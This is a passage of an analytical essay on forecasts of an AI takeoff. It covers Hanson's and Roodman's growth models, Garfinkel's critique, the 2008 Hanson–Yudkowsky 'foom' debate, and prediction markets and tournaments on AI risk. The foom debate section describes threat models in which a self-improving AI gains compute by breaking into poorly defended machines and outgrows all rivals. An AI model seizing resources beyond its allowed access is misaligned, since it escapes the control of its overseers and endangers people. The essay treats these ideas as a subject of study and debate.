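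On 5 June 1998, in a message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson estimated that a jump to a faster growth mode was about 50 years away. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), an essay he published the same month, concludes that the world might reach very fast growth in "roughly another century and a half".

The essay doesn't use growth modes at all. It treats growth as the result of how much people are willing to invest and how good the available projects are. Let x be the fraction of the world's capital that goes into making more capital, divided by the fraction of a project's benefits that its investor gets to keep. For typical attitudes to risk and delay, Hanson's equations imply

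growth of consumption per person = (3% × x − n) / (1 − x)

where n is population growth. With x at 68% and n at 1.4%, Hanson's figures for 1995, growth is 2%. At 90% it would be 13%, and as x approaches 100% it becomes unlimited. Hanson estimated that x had risen from 13% in 1750 to 68% in 1995. At that average pace it would reach 100% around 2140.

The two dates come from different mechanisms. In the essay, many ordinary technologies slowly move the world up this curve by creating enough good investments, and bottlenecks such as training specialists keep any single invention from doing this quickly. The growth-mode projection extends a pattern of sudden jumps without explaining what causes them. Both could be right, because the essay allows an exception for a technology that improves almost every form of capital, and cheap machine workers might qualify. But the forecasts are more than a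 century apart, even though the same person made them in the same year from much the same history, so the choice of curve seems to matter more than the data.

### Roodman's random history

The economist David Roodman tried to give the hyperbolic curve a proper statistical basis. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation in San Francisco, so his work, unlike Kremer's, has a link to the world that critics have in mind. To estimate world output, Roodman multiplied population estimates by income per person, mostly using figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison. For 10,000 BC he assumed a subsistence income of $400 a year. His series rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

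Leaving out some technicalities, his model is

growth rate of y = s × y^B + δ + random shocks

Here y is world output, s reflects investment, and δ is a constant that allows for depreciation. B measures how strongly growth depends on size. Growth is exponential if B is zero and follows Kremer's hyperbola if B is one. Any B above zero is enough for an explosion, which would come after 1/(s × B × y₀^B) years without shocks or depreciation.

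Roodman's model treats shocks in a new way. Researchers had usually fitted a smooth curve and treated departures from it as separate errors, but in his model a shock affects all later growth. A plague, for example, shrinks the economy, which then grows more slowly, so an invention may come centuries late. The model therefore gives a range of possible histories from any starting point, and Roodman chose the parameters that made each observation most likely given the one before.

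Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. The median date for infinite output is 2047, and other selections of the data give dates from 2041 to 2060. Under the model, the probability that growth never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman takes the infinities as a sign that the world economy is less stable than economists usually assume, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that economic activity depletes, output in one simulation shot up and then collapsed to zero.

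His theoretical argument for this is perhaps stronger than the date. Textbook models produce steady growth because they assume some input, such as population or technology, grows at a fixed rate. If output affects the growth of every input, the economy almost always takes off or decays instead of growing steadily. American population growth has fallen from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person has kept growing at about 1.7%. Economists have no simple explanation for that steadiness, so they should be less confident that it will last.

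The model fits recent decades badly. Growth in the century after 1820 was faster than it predicts, and since 1960 growth has fallen further behind its predictions. Ignoring shocks and depreciation, an explosion in 2047 with B at 0.55 requires growth of about 6.5% in 2019 and almost 9% in 2026, two to three times the actual rates. The predicted date has also moved later as data were added. When Roodman stopped the data in 2000, the median was 2031, so another nineteen years of ordinary growth delayed the predicted explosion by sixteen years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth in the last half-century lagged far behind the long-run trend, though it still argues that the trend makes radical acceleration possible.

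### Garfinkel's critique

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who had commented on drafts of Roodman's paper, wrote the most thorough criticism of the hyperbolic reading. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) found "very little empirical support" for a hyperbolic trend before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. When Garfinkel fitted a curve to population before 1700, the exponent corresponding to B came out between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so the data cannot rule out exponential growth.

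Kremer had anticipated part of this, arguing that random errors in ancient population figures should hide a hyperbolic pattern, because an underestimate at one date makes the following growth look too fast for the population. He also got similar results from other data sets and from the period after 200 BC. Roodman raised or lowered the older output figures, changing the earliest ones most, and his median year stayed between 2043 and 2050. These checks help with random or proportional errors, but less so if several historians copied the same guess. Much of the pattern after 200 BC also comes from the last few centuries, when growth clearly sped up.

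Garfinkel thinks a single transition around the Industrial Revolution explains the record at least as well. Farming societies depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy, most people were poor and uneducated, and organised research hardly existed. When these conditions changed together, growth could have jumped to a new level without continuing an older trend.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a long exchange under Garfinkel's post. He accepted that the population estimates from AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration, but objected that a series of separate exponentials has more adjustable parameters and so should get less credit for fitting the data. He also offered a check that does not need precise data. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BC, it would have increased about 13,000-fold before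 AD 1. Kremer's figures imply an increase of about 42-fold. However, the result depends heavily on the assumed growth after AD 1. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold, and bad data could explain the difference between that and 42-fold.

In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel mostly tested whether B equals one, while an explosion only needs B to be above zero. This is fair, but Garfinkel's range for the period before 1700 doesn't exclude zero either. Roodman conceded that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, all of which may be in the past. He added that Hanson's jumps have much the same result as a smooth hyperbola. If an economy that doubles in weeks jumps again after a few doublings, the next jump comes soon afterwards, and the one after that sooner still.

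Garfinkel and Christiano ended their exchange closer together than their opening positions suggest. Garfinkel called the two readings of history "at least comparably plausible", and Christiano said he could conclude only "maybe, maybe not" about a takeoff from the record. Christiano thought that was still enough to reject a strong presumption that the future will resemble the recent past. Hanson was more confident about what history could show, and in 2008 he used his growth modes to argue against Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast of a takeoff inside a single AI project.

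## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate of 2008

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to transform the world, more likely than not within a century. But Hanson expected a global takeoff, in which the whole economy would move to a faster growth rate, as it had after farming and industry. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected a local one, in which a single AI would improve itself within weeks or hours until it was far more capable than anything else on Earth. He called this going "foom". Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that one hand-coded AI would jump without warning from almost no power to overwhelming power, and he thought Yudkowsky would put the chance above 10%.

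Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias, their shared blog, which an Oxford institute sponsored. After a minor exchange in June, the main one ran from 12 November 2008 into December. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, and the economist James Miller wrote guest posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected the whole debate in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

### A company that improves its own tools

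Hanson opened with the business plan of an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of improvement, selling a few minor patents along the way but using the better tools mainly to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He pointed out that tools have always helped people improve other tools, but that bursts of such improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had noticeably changed the growth rate of the world economy.

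The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart published a plan to use computers to augment human intellect, including that of the people building the computers. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should do better.

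Yudkowsky answered in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" that the mouse had not improved the part of the process that mattered. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing consists of struggling with the typewriter, a tool he expected to make people 20% more productive would make them only 2% more productive, because most of the work happens in brain circuits that a screen cannot rewire. A small team also gets nearly all its technology from outside. If it creates 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own productivity speeds up that progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky wrote that the result would have been different if each mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

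So they more or less agreed about why Engelbart failed, and disagreed about whether his failure said anything about AI.

### When the optimiser rewrites itself

Yudkowsky distinguished an optimiser, meaning any process that searches for good designs, from the designs it finds. He argued that the designs rarely change the optimiser. Natural selection produced cats without being redesigned by them, and human brains produced science, which has so far left the brain's circuits as they were. Sex is one of the rare exceptions, because it changed how natural selection itself works. An AI that could rewrite its own thinking algorithms would use each improvement in its search for the next one, which Yudkowsky called recursion.

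His simplest illustration was a bond. Someone who spends the interest each year accumulates income in a straight line, y = m × t. Someone who reinvests it has

dy/dt = m × y

which is exponential growth. Technology already grows roughly exponentially while human brains stay the same. Yudkowsky argued that if the technology also improved the researchers, the curve should bend upwards again.

Yudkowsky did not think recursion was enough by itself. An optimising compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster. If one makes itself 20% faster, it has time to find a few more improvements on the next pass, which brings the total to 24%, then 24.8%, and never more than 25%. Each gain leads to another only a fifth as large, a ratio of 0.2, which Yudkowsky called k, a symbol borrowed from nuclear physics. In the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more,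 and the reaction doubled every two minutes, whereas it would have died away if k had been 0.9994. The most impressive self-improving program Yudkowsky knew of was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It could revise its own rules of thumb and the rules it used for revising them. It became champion at a war game and then ran out of useful changes.

Yudkowsky used evolution to argue that a better AI could pass k = 1. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees, and their brains are only about four times as large, yet humans build things that chimpanzees can't understand. Evolution also didn't need ten times as long for each further step towards human intelligence. He took this as evidence that returns to better brain designs had not diminished, at least up to the human level. He also expected sudden jumps. One team might have an insight that made a whole class of problems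 easy, as calculus did for physics, or an AI might gain thousands of times more computing power by renting it or breaking into poorly defended machines.

Hanson replied that a factor of four in brain size was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns. People generally take the easiest gains first, and he saw no reason why a mind searching for ways to improve itself would be different.

Yudkowsky went further in "Recursive Self-Improvement", where he claimed that an AI would almost certainly either flatline or foom. Steady progress at a human pace would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. This seems to be the weakest step in his argument. Shulman had written down a simple version of the problem, for a project whose researchers run on computers:

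ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here s is knowledge of how to design the researchers, h is the amount of hardware, and e is how many researchers each unit of hardware can run. If e is proportional to s^γ, this is the economists' idea production function, with hardware as research effort and γ in place of φ. So if γ is below one and hardware is fixed, knowledge keeps growing, but its growth rate gradually falls. When γ is one half, for example, knowledge grows with the square of time. If hardware grows exponentially, knowledge can grow at a steady rate. With γ still at one half, hardware that doubles every year would double knowledge every six months. The keyhole is therefore much wider than Yudkowsky allowed, at least for a project that can add hardware over months and years.

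Hanson's less mathematical objection was that a start-up could make a similar argument. It could show that in nearly all possible models, demand for its product grows either much slower or much faster than the interest rate, and then claim that a 0.1% chance of the faster growth makes it a wonderful investment. Investors rightly ignore such arguments, because very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions.

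### Leaks, trade and the length of a lead

In "Friendliness Factors", Hanson listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap is larger if winning one round helps a firm win the next, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It is smaller if information leaks, if rivals share standards, or if they need to buy inputs from each other. He argued that early humans took over from other primates because useful genes hardly ever cross between species. Farmers and industrialists could copy one another, so the pioneers gained much smaller leads. Hanson expected AI to resemble farming and industry in this respect.

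Hanson also thought futurists underestimate how much everyone depends on trade. They tend to imagine a small group that can make everything it needs, but groups that specialise and trade are far more capable. In a 2010 post included in the book, he compared minds to cities. Land around New York is worth trillions because of how the city is organised, but nobody expects a planner to discover a brilliant theory of cities and build a better New York from scratch. Cities work because people got many details right, and Hanson thought minds were much the same.

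Yudkowsky thought the gap between humans and chimpanzees was the better comparison. An AI could install an improved memory algorithm immediately, but a human brain could not use it, and even an AI with a different design would struggle to. He did not expect trade to protect people either. Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. But the law leaves out the work of explaining a job, supervising it and checking the result. An AI that thinks thousands of times faster than a human would be unlikely to spend what felt like a year explaining a job to one when the answer would come back slowly and probably be wrong.

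A lead matters more when everyone is growing faster. A project three months ahead of its nearest rival is 19% better if capability doubles every year, and about 8,000 times better if it doubles every week. Hanson recognised this in "Stuck In Throat", where he wrote that the hardest thing to believe in Yudkowsky's story was an AI that might double its abilities in an hour, far faster than rivals could react.

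But the same arithmetic is also a problem for Hanson's view. He thought ems would probably come before hand-coded AI, in roughly two to six decades, and he could not see how the leading em project could be much more than a year ahead. He expected the economy to double every week to every month once ems arrived. A leader that doubled every month on its own for a year would be about 4,000 times its original size before the next project started. Hanson therefore needed a reason why the leader could not grow alone. He suggested that the first ems would be expensive, that regulators and customers might take months or years to accept them, and that the leader would find it more profitable to sell them than to hoard them.

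Shulman disputed this last point. He argued that the first project with cheap ems could copy its best engineers for less than its rivals paid human ones, and use the copies to make even cheaper ems. If it scanned only loyal people, the copies might also work together better than any cartel in history. Hanson called the cost argument a "basic economic confusion". He replied that using an em costs its owner the rent someone else would have paid for it, so a project's own ems are not really cheap. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could raise all the money it needed on the capital markets.

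Hanson was right about the cost, but his answer works only if rivals can rent the ems. A leader that keeps them to itself gives up some income but gets research that nobody else can buy. Shulman thought this trade was worthwhile, because selling the technology would soon reveal the secret. He also expected governments to seize any such project, and Miller imagined the American and Chinese militaries each taking reckless risks for fear the other would win. Hanson replied in "Total Tech Wars" that a total war exists whenever a substantial group believes it exists, so talking about AI in this way could help bring one about.

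### Facts typed in by hand

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. After Eurisko, Lenat concluded that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. He started Cyc, a project to enter huge numbers of common-sense facts by hand until a program knew enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson, who had spent nine years as a computer researcher before becoming an economist, found this theory plausible. If intelligence is mostly accumulated content, a new architecture won't let one project get far ahead of the others. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, because no other source came close to its size and range.

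Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He suggested replacing all its English words with random symbols and seeing whether the program still knew anything about the world. He thought it might be able to count but would have no idea what Paris was. A chimpanzee could be trained to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" without understanding any of them, he argued, and its brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. He also did not expect AIs to trade knowledge. He noted that AI programmers in 2008 could get raw data from elsewhere but did not buy ready-made learned content to plug into a new program.

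### An economist's method

Before the debate, at a conference in Oxford, Hanson had suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth rates. This surprised Yudkowsky, who wrote that it seemed like "something only an economist would try to do".

Hanson preferred what both men called the outside view, predicting a new case from the record of similar ones. He used the sequence of growth modes as that record. Yudkowsky accepted this method for familiar problems, such as guessing when a project will finish, but said it fails when the underlying causes change. Engineers who think at human speed produced Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, and he argued against expecting the same pace from engineers who think a million times faster. In such cases he wanted to model the causes and draw only loose conclusions, such as "things should speed up here".

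Hanson replied that every comparison relies on an abstraction, which should be judged by whether it is useful for the purpose. For example, a hammer's weight matters for carrying it, and its colour matters for hanging it on a wall. He argued that economists had spent decades testing their abstractions about innovation against data, while Yudkowsky had invented his own. He thought people should test ideas on familiar things before applying them to the distant future.

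Yudkowsky underestimated economics at one point. He wrote that economists treat discoveries as coming out of a black box, and invited correction. Hanson and another commenter directed him to endogenous growth theory, which tries to explain technical progress, and Hanson recommended Martin Weitzman's work on how old ideas combine into new ones. Yudkowsky retracted his claim, but he wasn't very impressed after reading some of this work. In such models, 100 ideas give 161,700 possible combinations of three, so there are always more ideas than people to explore them. He objected that history supports only this conclusion, and that any other theory with plenty of unexplored ideas would fit just as well. The objection is good and applies equally to Hanson's growth modes, since several different curves fit the same history.

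Yudkowsky also read Hanson's 1998 growth model and noticed that workers in it became cheaper but never faster. Hanson explained that economists usually start with a single quantity of labour that combines the number of workers, their hours and how fast they think. Yudkowsky answered that nine women can't have a baby in one month. He argued that anyone with computers a hundred times as fast could run either a hundred times as many researchers or the same researchers a hundred times as fast, and would choose whichever worked better, so faster computers must help at least as much as faster researchers would. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers separately.

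The causal argument seems better on direction, since it would be very odd if much faster researchers made no difference to progress. But it doesn't provide a growth rate or a lead time, and the debate about local takeoff depends on both. Hanson's method produces numbers without explaining them, and he himself estimated a 25% to 50% chance that his series of growth modes would not continue.

### Three sequels

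In June 2011 the two men debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. In a blog post afterwards, Hanson said the key question was how big the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. A single team could get far ahead through a few enormous insights but not through many small ones.

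Two years later Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated his case in the language of economics. He now called the central issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking power an AI gets when it spends its thinking power on improving itself. He sketched a scenario for each range of k:

- **k below one.** Performance rises only with the logarithm of effort. A million copies of a genius achieve little more than one, and life continues much as before.
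- **k slightly above one.** AIs speed up growth gradually, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of total progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it.
- **k far above one.** The first AI with lasting returns rewrites its software, takes or buys more hardware, solves the problem of predicting protein structures, and soon has its own molecular factories.

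Yudkowsky chose the word "microeconomics" because an AI would behave more like a firm than like a pile of uranium, looking for the best return and trying to get round any obstacle. He also set the outside view against the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that past statistical patterns can fail when people change the behaviour behind them. He wanted each side to write down its return-on-investment curves, so that people could use historical evidence to rule some of them out, but he left most of this work as an open problem. He had borrowed economists' questions and vocabulary but had hardly any economic estimates to go with them.

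Dai and Crowley's wiki summary, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, also lists Hanson's 2014 post "I Still Don't Get Foom", which was prompted by Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Hanson made the same objection to Bostrom as to Yudkowsky. He saw no reason why one small project should suddenly become better at innovation than the rest of the world combined.

### The predictions in late 2026

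Neither man foresaw how AI would arrive. They mostly compared ems with "hand-coded" AI, and today's leading systems, which learn from enormous amounts of data, are neither. Hanson's predicted range for the arrival of ems does not begin until 2028, but his guess that they would come first now looks wrong.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, as the leading AI companies did not build their models on its hand-written facts. His view of how much computing power AI would need was a poor guide to what happened. He suspected that a mind roughly as formidable as a human one could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. That may be possible in principle, but companies have needed huge data centres to train their best models.

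The argument about architecture and content has no clear winner. Language models became capable by training on trillions of words, which supports Lenat's view that a mind has to know a great deal. But they learned this content with a fairly simple, general architecture, as Yudkowsky would have expected. The most important part of that architecture, the transformer, is also an example of what Hanson meant by leaks. Google researchers published it in 2017, and rival companies built their own models on it.

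Yudkowsky also doubted that an AI could match people at something like biology research without general intelligence. This looks partly right. OpenAI reported in "GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities" (November 2026) that its general-purpose models can design new proteins, though specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. But Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which could do almost nothing else, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, an AI solves that problem only after improving itself enormously.

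The evidence on leaks favours Hanson. Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) calculated that the best model anyone can download was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity. Developers now routinely start from a model someone else trained, which is close to the trade in learned content that Yudkowsky thought unlikely until AIs were very sophisticated.

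But these figures may understate the leading companies' advantage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones. AI writes most of their code and does a growing share of their research. In this respect they resemble UberTool much more than Engelbart's team did, except that they also sell their tools to others. An industry with a few leaders is more concentrated than the dozens of competing groups Hanson pictured, but it is still very different from one in which a single project is far ahead of everyone else.

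Events have begun to test one of Yudkowsky's forecasts about recursion. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" he allowed that programmers might push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, and said this would count somewhat against him. But on his analysis, the AI should not go on rising smoothly past the level of a very smart human without an intelligence explosion. AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and no local takeoff has followed. In "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026", METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI's help. On that estimate, progress has sped up without an intelligence explosion. However, people still do part of the research, so nobody has yet seen the fully closed loop that Yudkowsky was writing about.

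Both men have since assessed the debate, and neither has conceded. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games and within days surpassed the program that had beaten a world champion. Yudkowsky wrote that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was. Hanson answered that one big advance on a narrow task was little evidence about AI progress as a whole. In a 2023 post, "AI Risk, Again", he still thought a foom required several unlikely assumptions.

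Hanson and Yudkowsky can't settle their main disagreement until AI does nearly all AI research. It is still unclear whether returns to that research will diminish quickly, and whether a company could keep a decisive insight secret long enough to use it. A short lead is also less reassuring than it looks, because if progress becomes twice as fast, a three-month lead will mean about twice as large a gap in capability.

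## Prediction markets, forecasting tournaments and asset prices

Long before his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson proposed that people bet on questions nobody can settle yet, and that everyone else read the price as a probability. A prediction market trades contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 30 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 50% chance expects to make 20 cents on each one, and their buying pushes the price up. Researchers have since used markets, forecasting tournaments and ordinary bond prices to estimate when an AI takeoff might come and how dangerous it would be.

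### Prices as pooled knowledge

The theory behind using market prices as forecasts draws on Friedrich Hayek, then at the London School of Economics. He argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that nobody has all the knowledge an economy needs, because each person knows only a little about their own trade and surroundings. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without having to know why. Hayek was arguing against central planning, so his point was about coordination, not forecasting. Later economists extended it to the future, arguing that the price of a share or bond should already reflect what traders know, since anyone who knew better could make money by trading.

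Economists at the University of Iowa tested this on the 1988 presidential election with a small market that grew into the Iowa Electronic Markets, where each trader can risk at most $500. Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz later compared the market with 964 polls from the five elections up to 2004 and found the market closer to the final result 74% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to the polls, because a June poll measures opinion in June and isn't a forecast of the November result. When the political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien corrected the polls for the way early leads usually shrink, the polls beat the market. So prices pool information well, but a good statistical treatment of public data may do it just as well.

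### Betting on science and policy

In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) complained that academics succeed much more by being popular and eloquent than by being right. He proposed "idea futures", markets where people bet on the eventual answers to scientific questions, which he also promoted among the Extropians and at the hypertext company Xanadu. His example was Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift geologists in 1915 thought was impossible. Wegener could have offered to bet on it at odds that implied a 20% chance. His critics would then have had to accept that estimate or risk their own money to push it down.

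A second example shows how a market could pay for research. A foundation that wants to know the mass of the neutrino subsidises a market on the question instead of choosing a laboratory. The market price implies a 4% chance that the mass is above some threshold. A laboratory spends $300,000 on an experiment and concludes the chance is at most 0.1%. It quietly bets against a high mass, publishes its result, and sells its bets once the price drops to 0.7%, for a gain of $400,000.

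*Prediction Markets for Science* (2015), a post on the blog Simply Statistics, objected that only experiments provide real information about a hypothesis. Few traders will have done one, so most of them contribute opinions. Hanson's laboratory answers this in principle, but so far the better evidence comes from replication studies. According to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018), a market predicted very well which of 21 social-science findings from *Nature* and *Science* would hold up when Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiments. Thirteen (62%) did. The market's average forecast was 63%, but a simple survey of the same traders averaged 61%. Evidently the traders' opinions were already informative, and betting added little. Unlike questions about AI takeoff, replications also give an answer within a year or two.

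Hanson's most ambitious proposal, in *Futarchy*, is a form of government in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and betting markets choose the policies most likely to raise it. The slogan is "vote values, but bet beliefs". Each proposed policy would have two markets, one in welfare if the policy passes and one in welfare if it fails. If the policy fails, traders in the first market get their money back. If the first market's welfare forecast is clearly higher than the second's, the policy becomes law. Hanson argues that speculators know more than officials, citing orange juice futures that improve on government weather forecasts in Florida and markets inside Hewlett-Packard that beat the company's own forecasts of printer sales.

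The economist Tyler Cowen doubted that anyone can separate values from beliefs so neatly. The conditional bets can also be misleading. Suppose a government would pass an emergency AI law only if it had secret evidence of danger. Traders who understood this would expect a bad future if the law passed, even if the law itself helped, and their bets would lead to its rejection. Deciding some proposals at random would remove this bias, but few voters would accept that. No country has tried futarchy. Hanson noted on Overcoming Bias that the paper, public since 2000, attracted more attention once people began to discuss using futarchy to run blockchain organisations.

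The American government nearly ran a large prediction market in 2003. Hanson helped design the Policy Analysis Market for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Traders would have bet on political stability, economic growth and military activity in eight Middle Eastern countries, and on combinations such as the effect of an American withdrawal on unrest. On 28 July two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced it as a market in terrorism and assassination, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. The examples that caused the outrage, such as the murder of Yasser Arafat, came from sample screens on the project's website. Hanson later compared several hundred press articles about it and found that the better-informed ones were more favourable to the project. The critics' worry that terrorists might profit from their own attacks was not absurd, but the planned stakes were too small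 to make such attacks worthwhile.

### A market that works with one trader

A prediction market on a hundred yes-or-no questions has more possible combinations of answers than there are atoms in a human body, so most combinations will never attract two people who want to take opposite sides at the same time. Economists call such markets thin. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson 2003) solves this with an automated market maker that always offers to trade. It works like an ordinary market when many people trade and as a scoring rule when only one person does. A scoring rule is a formula that pays forecasters more the better their forecasts turn out to be.

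The logarithmic version, which Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, analysed in more detail, uses a cost function:

C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

Here q₁ is the number of shares that traders hold in the first outcome, q₂ the number in the second, and so on. Each share pays 1 if its outcome happens. The sponsor chooses b, which determines how much money it takes to move the price. A trade costs the difference between C after it and C before it. The current price of outcome i is

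pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

so the prices always add up to one, as probabilities should.

With two outcomes and b = 100, both prices are 50% before anyone trades, and C is 100 × ln 2, or 69.3. To raise the first price to 60%, a trader has to buy 40.5 shares, which makes e^(q₁/100) equal to 1.5. C rises to 91.6, so the shares cost 22.3, or about 55 cents each. The table shows what happens if a trader raises the price further.

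| Price moved from 50% to | Shares bought | Cost | Profit if the outcome happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5 | 22.3 | 18.2 |
| 80% | 138.6 | 91.6 | 47.0 |
| 99% | 459.5 | 391.2 | 68.3 |

The profit never exceeds 69.3, so that is the most the sponsor can lose, however many people trade. With n equally likely outcomes at the start, the maximum loss is b × ln n. The maximum loss for a market with a thousand outcomes is therefore only about ten times that for a market with two.

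The sponsor's loss is in effect a payment for information, and the payment is tiny when probabilities are small. A trader who correctly moves the price from 50% to 60% can expect to gain 2.0, while one who correctly moves it from 1% to 2% can expect to gain about 0.4. This market would therefore pay very little for the discovery that a catastrophe is twice as likely as previously estimated, even though that discovery may matter enormously to society.

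IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, later paid for two markets built on Hanson's work. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson 2013) describes the first, DAGGRE, which ran from September 2011 to May 2013 with about 100 questions on foreign affairs at a time and about 300 users a month. Its successor, SciCast, was to have around 1,000 questions on science and technology and ten times as many users. Both were small compared with financial markets, and neither paid people according to how well they forecast.

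### Bets that nobody can collect

A contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone is worth nothing to any buyer, because no buyer would be alive to collect. Its price would therefore be close to zero even if all traders thought extinction likely.

Markets on distant events short of extinction have a different problem. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI disaster happens before 2100, and it trades at 10 cents. A trader certain that none will happen can sell the contract, but must set aside 90 cents to cover a possible payout. If the trader is right, the 90 cents become $1 in 2100, a return of about 0.14% a year. Almost any savings account pays more, so traders have little reason to correct the price. A market can reduce this problem by investing the stakes while traders wait. Hanson also pointed out that people like Wegener could sell their bets as opinion shifted, long before anyone judged the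 question. But the price then depends on whether opinion will shift in time, and it might not if AI killed everyone quickly.

### Metaculus, Manifold and the superforecasters

People worried about AI mostly turned to forecasts without large stakes. The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin helped start Metaculus in 2015, a year after Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Metaculus users enter probabilities, earn points for accuracy and see a combined forecast, but the site isn't a market. On Manifold, which is a few years younger, anyone can open a market on almost any question, and users trade mainly with play money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that the argument for efficient markets hardly applies to either site, because it relies on people getting rich by correcting mistakes.

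Both sites also need questions with clear answers, which are hard to write for a vague concept like general AI. The best-known Metaculus question on general AI resolves only when a single system passes a tough version of the Turing test, has general robotic abilities and does well on several tests of knowledge. A system that can't control a robot arm could still transform the economy, but the question would stay open.

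Forecasting tournaments come from psychology as much as economics. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist now at the University of Pennsylvania, spent two decades collecting predictions from 284 political experts and found that many did little better than simple rules of thumb. In 2011 IARPA began a four-year tournament on world events. Hanson's DAGGRE took part, and a team led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers won. They called their most accurate 2% of forecasters "superforecasters". As part of the project, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found that a prediction market was more accurate than the simple average of people's stated probabilities, but less accurate than an average that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. This makes the lack of real money on Metaculus less worrying than economic theory suggests, at least for questions that close within a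 year or so.

Tetlock later helped to found the Forecasting Research Institute, whose research director, Ezra Karger, is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some of them specialists in AI. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and then read the arguments of other teams. Nobody could score forecasts for 2100, so the organisers asked people to predict what the other participants would say and rewarded accuracy on that. They also offered prizes for persuasive arguments. The medians for 2100 were:

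| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

(The first two rows give the answers of experts on AI, and the third those of all experts.)

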